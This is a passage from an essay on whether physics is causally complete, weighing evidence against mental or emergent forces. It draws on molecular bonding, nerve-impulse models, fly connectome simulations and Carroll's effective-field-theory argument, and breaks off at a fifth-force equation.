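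The calculation also explains why the molecule has only two atoms. Electrons can take the plus state only if their spins are opposite, and spin has just two values, so a third electron cannot share that state. This simple version gives about two-thirds of the measured binding energy. In 1933 Hubert James and Albert Coolidge used a more flexible formula for the electrons' state and came within about 1 per cent of the measured value.

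Nernst was right that the physics of 1909 lacked something, which turned out to be a new general theory of motion. That theory applies both to an electron in a hydrogen molecule and to one crossing a vacuum tube. This episode counts against the belief that physics at any given date is complete. It also counts against special forces, because the gap appeared only in combinations of atoms, yet physicists filled it with a law that isn't specific to them.

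The philosopher Brian McLaughlin argues that quantum mechanics ended emergentism as a serious scientific hypothesis. In a passage that Spurrett quotes, McLaughlin says there is "not a scintilla of evidence" for configurational forces, which are forces that exist only when particles are arranged in certain ways. Both McLaughlin and Spurrett note that discussion of emergentism declined sharply soon after quantum mechanics arrived.

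Spurrett goes further and says that strong emergence has not been a serious question since the 1920s. He reasons that biologists had already shown life to be chemical and mechanical, and physicists had now shown chemistry to be physical. This gives too much weight to Heitler and London's work on one small molecule. Nobody in the 1920s could calculate the behaviour of a protein, and philosophers of chemistry still dispute whether quantum mechanics alone accounts for the shapes of larger molecules. Heitler and London did remove the best existing example of a special force, so strong emergence remained possible but emergentists had no established example of it.

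### Did this evidence make philosophers physicalists?

Papineau also uses the history to explain a change in philosophical opinion. The logical positivists of the early twentieth century debated whether all sciences should share one method but paid little attention to whether everything is physically constituted. The view that everything is physical became prominent in the 1950s and 1960s. In a separate paper, Papineau attributes this change to an "evidential shift" rather than philosophical fashion.

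Historians have done little to confirm Papineau's chronology. A 2011 blog post, *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism*, praised the essay but noted that parts were explicitly speculative and asked whether any detailed history supported it. One of the two people who replied had been researching vitalism and endorsed Papineau's account of energy conservation, but neither discussed the 1950s. Part of Normandin and Wolfe's collection *Vitalism and the Scientific Image* covers twentieth-century debates, which is consistent with Papineau's view that vitalism persisted after Helmholtz.

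The timing of physicalism's spread fits his biological evidence better than his chemical evidence. If the chemical bond had been decisive, physicalism should have spread in the 1930s. A successful mathematical model of the nerve impulse appeared in 1952 and the structure of DNA in 1953, a few years before Smart's well-known defence of physicalism in 1959. Smart argued mainly that physicalism is the simpler theory, but he also remarked that science increasingly allows us to see organisms as physico-chemical mechanisms. So at least one leading physicalist had the biological evidence in mind. That doesn't show that the evidence changed many minds, because the decline of positivism could also have revived interest in what things are made of.

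Vicente (2006), in *On the Causal Completeness of Physics*, also objects that belief in completeness is much older than the evidence from physiology. Epicureans held it in antiquity and Leibniz in the seventeenth century, but Newtonians gave it up. In modern times it has tended to accompany belief in certain conservation laws, so these laws may explain its popularity better than induction from past discoveries does. Vicente allows that present-day believers, unlike Leibniz, may still have enough inductive evidence for it.

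This matters more for the history of philosophy than for whether physics is complete. Philosophers may have become physicalists for poor reasons, but that doesn't weaken experimental evidence such as Buchner's finding that yeast juice can ferment sugar without living cells.

### How strong is the induction?

Tiehen raises two problems for the inference that all physical effects have sufficient physical causes because many have turned out to, though he does not claim to refute it. The fundamental laws of physics work equally well in both directions of time, and they relate an event such as a flame to an entire cross-section of its past, rather than to a single cause such as the striking of a match. Tiehen therefore takes seriously the view, which goes back to Bertrand Russell, that fundamental physics contains no causation. If so, it offers no examples of physical causes producing physical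 effects, and the induction loses much of its evidence.

His other problem is that physicalists must then show that causation itself is physical. They can't do so with an argument about what causes physical effects, since causal relations are not additional causes besides the events they connect. They might instead argue that physicalism about causation is the simplest view. But if simplicity is enough to justify that view, it is probably enough to justify physicalism about consciousness too, and the induction would be unnecessary.

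Both problems concern an argument for *physicalism* that depends on the notion of cause. The case against dynamical strong emergence can avoid that notion, because it needs only the claim that particles in special systems move as the laws for particles predict. One can describe the hydrogen molecule in those terms without taking a position on causation.

Deciding which past cases to count is more troublesome. A fair record of all proposed forces includes successes, such as the strong and weak nuclear forces, which physicists added in the twentieth century. But of the proposed forces that act only in systems organised in a certain way, none has been established. These are the better comparison for a mental force, which would also act only in such systems, whereas the nuclear forces act on particles of the right type wherever they are.

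A dualist may want to narrow the comparison again, to forces connected with consciousness. Chalmers has stressed a real difference between vitalism and doubts that consciousness is physical. Vitalists doubted that physical mechanisms could do what organisms do, such as grow and reproduce, so their reasons disappeared as biologists found the mechanisms. Most people who doubt that consciousness is physical do so because of what experience is like, and discoveries about mechanisms need not change that. But this reason supports the existence of something non-physical, not of a force. Anyone who claims that the mind moves ions is making a claim about what a body does, and in that respect is in the vitalist's position.

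Even with the right comparison, counting failures provides only limited evidence. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such inferences, assumes that the cases are alike and that every rate of success is initially equally likely. After $n$ failures and no successes, it gives the next case a $1/(n+2)$ probability of success. Three failures leave a one in five chance, and ten leave one in twelve. The historical cases are also not fully independent, because work on fermentation, the synthesis of urea and the growth of embryos all tested much the same idea, that living things need a vital force.

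Spurrett says his argument is not essentially inductive. He claims that current science has neither a place nor a need for non-physical forces, whatever happened to earlier candidates. This avoids the problem of counting, but the claim that there is no need is too strong when applied to the brain. Montero and Papineau, who defend the appeal to physiology, say that current physiology does not account for all bodily movements. They rely only on the fact that physiologists have not found any mental force.

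Montero worries that researchers may have found no special mental causes because they haven't looked properly. She and Papineau answer that no other method of investigation has revealed such causes either, so the lack of evidence is not due to physiologists' methods alone. This reply works only if some of the methods could have found such causes. They acknowledge that defending the induction fully would be "a substantial empirical task", which they do not attempt.

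Papineau (1993), in *Philosophical Naturalism*, is more confident. He writes that if minds filled gaps in physics, physicists would not need expensive particle accelerators, because they could find plenty of inexplicable physical events inside people's heads. He regards this possibility as absurd, but his joke assumes that such events would be large or common enough for a physicist to notice among everything else that happens in a brain.

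A mental force that acts only in awake brains is the hardest to rule out, because Buchner studied yeast juice and Helmholtz studied muscles cut from dead frogs, neither of which had a mind that could produce such a force. Suppose, for illustration, that someone initially gives a 50 per cent probability to there being no mental force, 25 per cent to one that acts throughout the nervous system, even in dissected tissue, and 25 per cent to one that acts only in awake brains. Suppose also that physiologists had a 95 per cent chance of detecting the widespread force if it existed, and a 10 per cent chance of detecting the other. After they find nothing, the probability of no mental force rises to 67.8 per cent, that of the widespread force falls to 1.7 per cent, and that of the force found only in awake brains rises to 30.5 per cent.

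| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of finding nothing | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mental force | 50% | 100% | 68% |
| Acts throughout the nervous system | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| Acts only in awake brains | 25% | 90% | 31% |

The probability of the widespread force has fallen almost to zero, but that of the force confined to awake brains has risen slightly because a rival hypothesis has been almost eliminated. The history of science lowers the probability of this second force only if the failure of other special forces was already a reason to start below 25 per cent. It probably was, because an awake brain contains the same kinds of ions and proteins as a sleeping one, and no known force switches on when familiar particles enter a new arrangement. Persuading dualists who treat brains as a special case would still require measurements from nerve cells in a conscious brain.

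## How well known physics predicts neurons

If a mind raised an arm by moving matter, it would have to act somewhere along a chain of events that physiologists have traced from the muscle back into the brain. The muscle contracts because electrical impulses run along its fibres. These impulses start when the motor nerve releases acetylcholine, a chemical that opens ion channels in the fibres' membranes. The nerve releases it when an impulse arrives from a motor neuron in the spinal cord. The motor neuron fires because other neurons have excited it across junctions called synapses, and those neurons have inputs of their own.

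Researchers took a long time to agree that the nerve impulse is electrical. *Two scientific perspectives on nerve signal propagation* recounts that Luigi Galvani traced muscle contraction to "animal electricity" in 1791. But the impulse is far slower than a signal in a wire (*Conduction in cardiac tissue* reports that Helmholtz measured 24.6 to 38.4 metres per second in frog nerve), and in the 1930s many biophysicists still thought that nerves conduct chemically. Alan Hodgkin largely settled the matter in 1939 by showing that the impulse's speed changes when the electrical resistance outside the nerve fibre is changed. This is what should happen if each stretch of the fibre excites the next by passing current to it.

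### The squid axon

The squid giant axon is a nerve fibre about half a millimetre wide, thick enough to thread a wire down the middle. Its impulse is hard to analyse because a change in the voltage across the membrane makes sodium ions flow in, and their charge changes the voltage further.

The voltage clamp breaks this loop. An amplifier compares the voltage across the membrane with a value chosen by the experimenter and supplies the current needed to hold the voltage at that value. That current equals the current passing through the membrane. According to *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels*, George Marmont began developing the device in Kenneth Cole's laboratory just after the Second World War.

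Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, used clamp recordings to write an equation for the membrane. They had made some of the recordings in a solution with choline in place of sodium, which let them separate the sodium current from the potassium current. Their equation is

$$I = C_M\frac{dV}{dt} + \bar g_K n^4 (V - V_K) + \bar g_{Na}\, m^3 h\,(V - V_{Na}) + \bar g_l (V - V_l)$$

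Here $I$ is the total current through a square centimetre of membrane, and $V$ is how far the voltage has moved from its resting value. The first term is the current that charges the membrane, which stores charge in proportion to its capacitance $C_M$. The other three are the currents of potassium ions, sodium ions, and a small leak of chloride and other ions. Each of these three currents is zero at a particular voltage ($V_K$, $V_{Na}$ or $V_l$) and grows with the distance from it. The constants $\bar g$ are the maximum conductances, which measure how easily the ions can cross the membrane.

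The quantities $n$, $m$ and $h$ lie between 0 and 1 and determine how much of that maximum is available at a given moment. All three follow the same kind of rule:

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = \alpha_n(1-n) - \beta_n n$$

The rates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend only on the voltage and the temperature. At the start of an impulse, $m$ rises quickly and sodium rushes in. Then $h$ falls, which stops the sodium inflow, and $n$ rises, which lets potassium out and brings the voltage back to rest.

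Hodgkin and Huxley saw little hope of calculating the changes in conductance from first principles, so they chose formulas that fitted the clamp recordings. The fourth power of $n$, for example, reproduces the slow start of the potassium current. A fifth or sixth power might have fitted better, but they did not think the improvement worth the extra complication.

Hodgkin and Huxley then used the equation to predict how an impulse travels freely along the axon, which they had not used to build it. The calculation needed the speed of the impulse, which was unknown, so they guessed a speed and worked out the voltage step by step. If the guess was wrong, the calculated voltage went towards plus or minus infinity, and only the right speed brought it back to rest. For a fibre whose radius, internal resistance and capacitance they had measured, the calculation gave 18.8 metres per second. The measured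 speed in the same fibre was 21.2 metres per second, so the prediction was 11 per cent too low, but they had adjusted nothing to improve it.

The equation also did well on other tests. It gave a firing threshold of about 6 millivolts, compared with about 8 in the experiment. The calculations also reproduced the short period after an impulse when the axon cannot fire again, and the impulse that sometimes follows when an inward current stops. However, they overestimated the exchange of potassium ions across the membrane during each impulse, an error that had no satisfactory explanation.

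Hodgkin and Huxley called their equations an empirical description and thought quite different ones might have worked as well. The experiment therefore doesn't show that electromagnetism and the structure of the membrane fully determine the rates. If an unknown influence acted on the membrane all the time, it would have affected the clamp recordings, and the equations fitted to them would have included its effect. But an influence that appeared only when the membrane was free to fire would have made the predictions fail, and they were accurate to within about a tenth. In this one axon, the membrane's behaviour under the clamp and the ordinary laws of circuits are enough to predict the impulse.

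Some researchers still disagree about what a nerve impulse physically is. *Thinking About the Nerve Impulse* questions whether the Hodgkin–Huxley model is complete and accurate, and *Spark or Sound*, a 2026 review, covers the dispute. The rival view is that the impulse is a mechanical wave in the fatty membrane, similar to sound. If that view prevailed, textbooks would have to change, but the wave would still obey the ordinary physics of heat and pressure, so the dispute does not support belief in a mental force.

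### Single channels

*The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* points out that Hodgkin and Huxley never mentioned ion channels in their papers. They did infer that the unknown mechanism must involve about six elementary charges moving together. Near the bottom of its range, the sodium conductance grows by a factor of about 2.7 for every 4 millivolts, while a single charge would need about 25 millivolts for the same effect because of random thermal motion. In 1973 Clay Armstrong and Francisco Bezanilla detected the tiny current that such charges produce as they shift inside the membrane.

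Three years later, Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann recorded from single channels. They pressed a fine glass pipette against a frog muscle fibre so that it collected current from a very small patch of membrane. *Celebrating 50 Years of Single-Channel Recording with the Patch Clamp* reports that the current jumped between a closed level and an open level, staying at each for a random length of time. The channels were acetylcholine receptors, which start the impulse in a muscle. *Statistical field theory of the transmission of nerve impulses* gives an example in which an open channel passes about 41 million ions a second. In 1998 Roderick MacKinnon and colleagues crystallised a potassium channel, and its structure explained how the pore passes potassium but keeps out the smaller sodium ion.

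Nobody can predict the moment at which a particular channel will open. Biophysicists predict the probability, so completeness has to apply to channels in its probabilistic form. Suppose that a channel is open half the time and a mind raises this to 51 per cent. Detecting the difference at three standard errors would take about 22,500 independent observations of the channel. In a cell with 10,000 such channels, the mind would add 100 to the number open at any moment, which chance alone makes vary by about 50 around 5,000. A bias that is very hard to detect in one channel can therefore have a noticeable effect on a whole neuron, provided that it pushes the channels in the same direction.

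### Giving a neuron the same input twice

If known causes determine when a neuron fires, the same input should produce nearly the same impulses (spikes) each time. In the best-known test, published in 1995, Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly injected the same current into neurons in slices of rat cortex. When the current was constant, the spike times drifted apart from one trial to the next, but when it fluctuated, as natural input does, the neurons fired at nearly the same moments in each trial. Experimenters have since observed the same thing in several kinds of neuron, according to *A Computational Study of Spike Time Reliability*.

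Ordinary channel noise is enough to produce the drift under constant current, so the drift need not come from a mind acting on the neuron. *Accurate and Fast Simulation of Channel Noise in Conductance-Based Model Neurons* reports that a simple simulated neuron with randomly opening channels shows the same contrast between constant and fluctuating input. Large fluctuations drive the voltage down at times, which reduces the channel noise.

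Synapses are a larger source of uncertainty. *The Effect of Neural Noise on Spike Time Precision* compares three sources of noise in a detailed model of a neuron from the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Random opening of voltage-gated channels spread the spike times by an average of only 0.02 to 0.15 milliseconds, depending on the conditions. Variation in the size of the packets of chemical that a synapse releases spread them by 0.03 to 0.6 milliseconds. Randomness in whether the synapse released a packet at all had the largest effect, spreading them by 1 to 7 milliseconds. An influence on release would therefore be the hardest to distinguish from noise, which is one reason some theories of quantum effects on the mind focus on synapses.

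At some moments, a small push can also have an unusually large effect. *Multiple Spike Time Patterns Occur at Bifurcation Points of Membrane Potential Dynamics* describes an experiment that slowly varied the strength of a fluctuating current in cortical neurons. Spike times stayed stable over wide ranges, but at certain strengths a slight change in the current shifted them a long way. A mind that acted only at such points could change spike times greatly with small pushes. However, it would have to find those points, and ordinary noise is amplified there just as much.

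Neurons in a living brain are less repeatable. *Synaptic Basis for the Generation of Response Variation in Auditory Cortex* reports that one neuron in the auditory cortex of an anaesthetised animal failed to fire in 2 of 11 presentations of the same tone. The neuron itself may still have been reliable, because activity in the rest of the brain differed between trials, and so the neuron's total input did too. Testing the neuron would require knowing that total input.

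### Circuits in the fly

The fruit fly's brain is small enough that researchers have mapped its wiring, called the connectome, down to individual synapses. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis to feed. *Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit* traces this response from sensation to muscle through relays of three or four synapses. When the researchers made neurons in the pathway sensitive to light and switched them on, each of them caused the proboscis to extend.

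In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues simulated the fly's central brain from its connectome. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, drifts back towards rest, and fires if its voltage reaches a threshold. The model has only one free value, the effect of a single synapse on the next neuron's voltage. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues modelled the part of the visual system that detects motion. They trained their model to estimate motion in video clips, without fitting it to any recordings from neurons, and then compared its simulated neurons with real ones.

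| | Shiu and colleagues | Lappalainen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the model | About 127,400 | 45,669 |
| Adjustable values | 1 | 734 |
| Compared with | 164 experimental results | Recordings from 26 studies |
| Main score | 91% correct | Preference for light or dark correct in all 32 cell types where it is known |

The 91 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because much of it comes from one easy screen. Shiu and colleagues activated 106 types of neuron and checked whether the fly extended its proboscis. The model predicted that 11 types would cause this, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. It was therefore right 95 per cent of the time, but answering "no" for every type would have been right 87 per cent of the time. Without this screen, the overall score falls to 84 per cent.

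Other results are harder to explain by chance. Simulated sugar activated the proboscis motor neuron in every run on the real connectome, but in only 1 of 100 runs after Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths. The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons thought to attract flies to weak salt would instead inhibit feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from taking strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

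Lappalainen and colleagues made 50 versions of their model, which reached different solutions to the same task. The perfect score in the table comes from pooling the ten best. The single best version got 30 of the 32 types right, and it also made a cell called Tm4 respond in the wrong direction to a flash. For one motion-detecting cell, some versions preferred upward motion, as the real cell does, some preferred downward motion, and some had no preference. These three groups had average errors of 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 on the video task, so a model can do the task almost equally well even when its neurons respond differently from the real ones.

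Wiring alone predicts less in some other cases. Shiu and colleagues cite studies of the worm *C. elegans* in which the connectome predicted poorly how activity spreads, partly because neurons also signal through chemicals that travel outside synapses. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* likewise says that researchers will have to disturb neurons to learn how well signals travel across the fly's brain.

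### Where an unknown influence could hide

All these models contain values fitted to data, and those values could include the effect of a steady unknown influence. Shiu and colleagues' model uses 0.275 millivolts for the effect of one synapse. If an unknown influence made every synapse a tenth stronger than ordinary chemistry alone would, chemistry would contribute 0.25 millivolts and the model's predictions would be the same. Accurate predictions show that neurons follow simple rules when they combine signals, but they don't show that known forces are the only source of those rules.

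The models' errors could also hide the effects of an unknown force. The fly models leave out electrical synapses and the slower chemical signals that alter how neurons respond, and Shiu and colleagues' model also assumes that every neuron is silent until something excites it. Such omissions would cause errors even if physics were complete. Shiu and colleagues investigated one error, their model's failure to show that a cell type called Usnea matters for feeding. They suspected that Usnea signals with small proteins called neuropeptides. When they reduced the activity of a gene that neurons need to process neuropeptides, the effect on feeding was the same as silencing Usnea, so the error likely has a chemical explanation. Most of the other errors have only plausible explanations, which is not a reason to suspect a new force but doesn't rule out a small one.

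The choice of what to study leaves the most room for an undetected effect of consciousness. Like Helmholtz's frog muscles, the isolated squid axons, frog muscle fibres and slices of rat cortex presumably had no conscious mind to act on them. The fly experiments used living, behaving animals, so they tested conscious brains if flies are conscious, which is disputed. Even then, they would not test for a power that only human brains have.

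### The missing test in a human brain

Critics of completeness argue that there is little or no experimental evidence for the conservation laws inside living bodies, and especially inside brains. *Is the Physical Causally Closed?* makes this argument, following the philosopher Uwe Meixner. The calorimeter experiments do provide such evidence for bodies. The argument is much fairer about brains, since nobody has measured whether ions and channels in a human brain move as physics predicts while the person thinks or decides.

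The usual reply is that every component examined so far behaves as expected. The neuroscientist Peter Clarke, whom Pitts quotes, thought that dualists attend to neuropsychology and neglect the more mechanistic branches of neuroscience. He thought a separate soul was still even remotely defensible only if it acted on the brain for very particular purposes, such as free will. In 1999, David Wilson calculated the smallest disturbance that would let a mind trigger a nerve impulse. He concluded that a mind would violate physical laws whether it opened sodium channels, released chemicals at synapses or opened the channels that receive those chemicals.

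This reply is persuasive because an awake brain contains the same kinds of protein as a brain slice in a dish. But tests on isolated parts cannot exclude laws that depend on a system's complexity, and only a direct test could do so.

A direct test would apply a voltage clamp to neurons in an awake person, perhaps during brain surgery. Because the clamp fixes the voltage, the cell's normal electrical input could not change how its voltage-gated channels behave. Researchers would measure how often those channels open while the patient rests and while the patient decides to move a hand. If physics is complete, the two rates should match after correcting for temperature and chemistry, whereas they should differ if a mind acts on the channels.

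The main difficulty would be ruling out ordinary chemical effects. Attention and arousal release substances that alter ion channels, and anaesthetics alter them too, so simply comparing an awake brain with an unconscious one would prove little. The voltage clamp also controls the voltage well only near the electrode, not in a neuron's distant branches. Before claiming a new force, researchers would have to block the known chemical signals and find that the difference remained.

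How much a negative result showed would depend on which neurons researchers chose. If a mind acted on one neuron in a thousand, recordings from a hundred neurons picked at random would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including an affected one. Researchers could improve the odds by starting with neurons that fire just before the hand moves. If those neurons fired exactly as their inputs required, researchers could then test the neurons that supplied the inputs.

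## Particle physics and the search for unknown forces

Sean Carroll argues that physicists can be confident that known physics holds in a thinking brain without taking measurements from one. They have tested the particles that make up a brain at energies far above any that occur in it, and he thinks collider or tabletop experiments would already have detected any force able to move an ion in a neuron.

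### Carroll's six steps

Carroll limits his claim to what he calls the everyday-life regime, the range of energies, densities and temperatures that a typical person meets. Brains and sunlight fall inside it. The early universe and the neighbourhood of a black hole fall outside, and so does dark matter, which has no noticeable effect on people. By "the laws of physics underlying everyday life" he means whatever particles, forces and rules account for events in that regime. He argues as follows:

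1. There are good reasons to believe that these laws take the form of an effective quantum field theory.
2. The Core Theory is a theory of that form, and it agrees with all experimental data so far within the everyday regime.
3. Within that framework, there are only two ways to modify the Core Theory: change how the known fields behave, or add new fields.
4. A change in the known fields large enough to matter would grossly violate what physicists expect of effective field theories, and experiments also limit such changes.
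5. Experiments imply that any additional fields are too massive, too weakly interacting or too rare to matter.
6. So there is good reason to believe that the laws underlying everyday life are completely known.

Much of the case depends on its first step, which relies on an argument by the physicist Steven Weinberg. He held that any theory will look like a quantum field theory at low energies if it meets four conditions. It must obey quantum mechanics and special relativity, it must contain particles at low energies, and widely separated collisions must not affect each other. Weinberg called this a "folk theorem" because nobody has proved it rigorously. If it is right, physicists working at low energies would find fields even if the deepest theory involved strings or a grainy spacetime.

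*Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024) traces the belief that small things determine large ones to experience with objects such as cloth, which is made of woven threads. Physicists later found that the belief held for atoms too, but it may not hold in quantum field theory. This is a reason for caution about Carroll's assumption that distant events have no direct influence, which physicists have also extended beyond the cases they have tested. It does not refute Carroll, because he does not argue from experience with objects such as cloth.

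Carroll contrasts effective field theory with Newton's law of gravity, which doesn't specify where it stops working. Newton's law turned out to fail where gravity is strong, as in the orbit of Mercury, but beforehand nobody could rule out that it would fail for weak gravity, high speeds or antimatter. An effective field theory has a stated limit, the cutoff energy. Carroll thinks that if the theory passes its tests below the cutoff, physicists can trust it wherever energies are below the cutoff, including places where nobody has tested it.

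### The Core Theory in one equation

Carroll writes the whole Core Theory as

$$\mathcal{A}=\int_{k<\Lambda}[Dg][DA][D\psi][D\Phi]\,\exp\Big\{i\int d^4x\,\sqrt{-g}\,\Big[\tfrac{1}{16\pi G}R-\tfrac14F_{\mu\nu}F^{\mu\nu}+i\bar\psi\gamma^\mu D_\mu\psi+|D_\mu\Phi|^2-V(\Phi)+\big(\bar\psi^i_L Y_{ij}\Phi\psi^j_R+\text{h.c.}\big)+\sum_a\mathcal{O}^{(a)}(\Lambda)\Big]\Big\}$$

The equation gives the amplitude $\mathcal{A}$ for one arrangement of the fields at the start to turn into another at the end. The squared magnitude of $\mathcal{A}$ is the probability that this happens.

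The outer integral adds up every way the fields could get from start to finish. The fields are gravity ($g$), the fields of electromagnetism and the nuclear forces ($A$), matter fields such as the electron's ($\psi$), and the Higgs field ($\Phi$). Each history of the fields contributes a complex number of the same size, and the expression in curly brackets sets its phase. Histories with similar phases reinforce each other, while the rest largely cancel. The inner integral adds the terms in the square brackets over all of space and time, and $\sqrt{-g}$ corrects for curvature. The condition $k<\Lambda$ leaves out waves with momentum above the cutoff $\Lambda$.

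| Term | What it describes |
|---|---|
| $\tfrac{1}{16\pi G}R$ | Gravity, as the curvature of spacetime |
| $-\tfrac14F_{\mu\nu}F^{\mu\nu}$ | The fields of electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces |
| $i\bar\psi\gamma^\mu D_\mu\psi$ | The motion of matter particles and their response to those fields |
| $\lvert D_\mu\Phi\rvert^2$ | The kinetic energy of the Higgs field |
| $-V(\Phi)$ | The potential energy of the Higgs field |
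| $\bar\psi^i_L Y_{ij}\Phi\psi^j_R+\text{h.c.}$ | The interaction with the Higgs field that gives matter particles mass |
| $\sum_a\mathcal{O}^{(a)}(\Lambda)$ | An infinite series of further terms, tiny at low energies |

Carroll points out that charged particles and the electromagnetic field are enough for all of human biology, without gravity, nuclear reactions or radioactive decay. Each term in the equation refers to fields at a single point, so the equation contains nothing like the switch in Carroll and Parola's strongly emergent law.

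Someone might attribute the mind to a hidden property of known particles instead of a new force. Carroll imagines electrons that can be "happy" or "sad". In quantum field theory, every additional state of a particle changes scattering rates, and the measured rates fit an electron with two spin states and no others. Chemistry leads to the same conclusion. An atom's innermost shell holds two electrons because spin has two values. If each electron could also be happy or sad, the shell would hold four, and lithium's third electron would join the other two instead of being loosely bound in the next shell.

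### Why unknown high-energy physics drops out

Nobody knows what happens at energies far above the cutoff, but Kenneth Wilson showed in the 1970s why this ignorance matters so little. Every field can be split into short waves, with momentum above the cutoff, and long waves, with momentum below it. Adding up the contributions of the short waves first leaves an equation for the long waves alone, which still describes fields that interact locally. The short waves affect only the constants in that equation, such as masses and charges. Physicists measure those constants, so their values already include the effects of whatever happens at high energies.

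A heavy particle makes a good example. Suppose two electrons exchange an unknown particle of mass $M$ that couples to each with strength $g$, and that momentum $q$ passes between them. In units that express mass and momentum as energies, the exchange contributes an amount proportional to

$$\frac{g^2}{M^2+q^2}=\frac{g^2}{M^2}\left(1-\frac{q^2}{M^2}+\frac{q^4}{M^4}-\dots\right)$$

At low momentum this is almost exactly the constant $g^2/M^2$, which describes a force between particles that are practically touching. The photon has no mass, so the electric force contributes $e^2/q^2$ instead. If the two couplings are equally strong, the new force is about $q^2/M^2$ times as strong as the electric force. An electron in a hydrogen atom has a momentum of roughly 4,000 electron volts. If the particle carrying the new force has a mass of $10^{11}$ electron volts, this ratio is about $10^{-15}$.

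Carroll makes the general point with the potential energy of a single simple field $\phi$:

$$V_{\text{eff}}(\phi)=\tfrac12m^2\phi^2+c_3\Lambda\phi^3+c_4\phi^4+\frac{c_5}{\Lambda}\phi^5+\frac{c_6}{\Lambda^2}\phi^6+\dots$$

The $c$'s are pure numbers and every term must have the same units, so each extra power of the field must be divided by one more power of the cutoff energy $\Lambda$. At an energy $E$ well below the cutoff, the $\phi^5$ term is suppressed by a factor of $E/\Lambda$ and the $\phi^6$ term by $(E/\Lambda)^2$. The series has infinitely many terms, but only the first few make a practical difference.

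This reasoning assumes that the $c$'s are close to one, an assumption physicists call naturalness. Carroll admits that this is only an expectation, though it holds in models where physicists know the full theory and can calculate the $c$'s. Similar reasoning predicts far too much energy in empty space and perhaps too heavy a Higgs boson, which gives some reason to doubt the assumption.

Even so, it is hard to see how a failure of naturalness could help a mind to move matter. Suppose one of the neglected terms had a coefficient large enough to change the force on the electron in a hydrogen atom by 1 per cent. If its effect grew as the square of the momentum, it would reach 100 per cent at a momentum of 40,000 electron volts. The electrons in old television tubes had more momentum than that, so engineers would have noticed the effect.

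### Comparing the energies

The cutoff applies to the energy that individual particles exchange, not to the total energy of an object. A brain uses about 20 watts, or more than $10^{20}$ electron volts per second, but the individual particles in it exchange only very small amounts of energy.

| Process | Energy (electron volts) |
|---|---|
| Motion of one proton in a speeding bullet | 0.01 |
| Moving ten elementary charges across a tenth of a volt to open an ion channel | 1 |
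| Breaking a bond between two carbon atoms | 3.6 |
| Removing the electron from a hydrogen atom | 13.6 |
| Fusing deuterium and tritium | $1.8\times10^7$ |
| Carroll's limit for everyday life | $10^9$ |
| Energy to which physicists have tested the Core Theory | $10^{11}$ |

Carroll deliberately sets his everyday limit high enough to include the nuclear reactions in the Sun. Protons in the Large Hadron Collider at CERN collide with a total energy of $10^{13}$ electron volts, but their many constituents share that energy. He therefore cautiously assumes that physicists have explored collisions between individual particles only up to $10^{11}$ electron volts.

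The everyday energy limit is a hundred times lower than the tested energy, and biological energies are much lower still. Carroll puts the electrochemical reactions in organisms under $10^2$ electron volts, so physicists would have to have overestimated the theory's range by a factor of a billion for the error to affect a living cell.

### Particles that nobody has found

An unknown particle could still take part in brain chemistry without changing how the known fields behave. It would have to be common and interact with ordinary matter much more strongly than neutrinos do. About ten trillion neutrinos pass through each square centimetre near the Earth every second, yet Carroll estimates that only about one interacts with a person's atoms in a lifetime.

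Crossing symmetry, a property of quantum field theory, makes it possible to search for such particles without examining a brain. To influence a brain, an unknown particle X has to act on something in ordinary matter, such as an electron. If it does this by exchanging a carrier particle Y, an electron and an X can scatter off each other. Rotating the diagram of this process by ninety degrees, and reading any particle that travels backwards in time as an antiparticle, gives a second process in which an electron and its antiparticle, the positron, annihilate into a Y, which then decays into an X and an anti-X. Crossing symmetry relates the amplitudes of the two processes, so if X can scatter electrons, colliding electrons and positrons with enough energy will sometimes produce it.

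X must have no electric charge and must not interact through the strong nuclear force, because physicists would otherwise have found it long ago. It would therefore pass through a detector without leaving a trace. Physicists could count such particles using the Large Electron–Positron Collider at CERN, which made large numbers of Z bosons, heavy particles that decay almost at once. Each additional kind of particle into which the Z can decay shortens its life, and quantum mechanics links a shorter life to a wider spread in its energy. By measuring that spread, physicists calculated that the Z decays into 2.9840 ± 0.0082 kinds of neutrino or similar particles.

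The Core Theory has three kinds of neutrino. The measured count is consistent with this, at about two standard errors below three and more than a hundred below four. The method would also have revealed a particle that the Z produced only a tenth as often as each kind of neutrino, because that particle would have raised the expected count to 3.1, some 14 standard errors above the measurement. Carroll concludes that there is no unknown particle lighter than half the Z's mass, about $4\times10^{10}$ electron volts, that interacts with matter at least as strongly as neutrinos.

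The count covers only particles that the Z decays into, so it would miss X if X interacts only through a new carrier. Physicists have other searches for that case, some of which Carroll cites. They look for collisions in which a photon flies off in one direction and nothing visible balances its momentum, which would suggest that unseen particles carried away the rest of the energy.

X might also be too heavy for existing colliders to make, but astronomical observations limit how common such particles can be. Their total mass cannot exceed that of dark matter, so near the Sun there can be at most about $3\times10^{11}/m$ of them per litre, where $m$ is the mass of each particle in electron volts. If $m$ is $10^{11}$ electron volts, that is three per litre, or about four in a human brain at any moment, which could hardly guide the movements of 86 billion neurons.

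### Forces between cells

Colliders are poor at detecting a field whose particles are very light and barely interact. Gravity shows that such a field can still have large effects. Nobody can detect a single graviton, but the pulls of all the particles in the Earth add up to keep people on the ground. The effects of an unknown field might add up in the same way, letting neurons, or even brains, influence each other through it.

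Physicists usually describe a possible fifth force by adding a term to the gravitational energy of two masses a distance $r$ apart:

$$V(r)=-G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r}\left[1+\alpha\,e^{-r/\lambda}\right]$$

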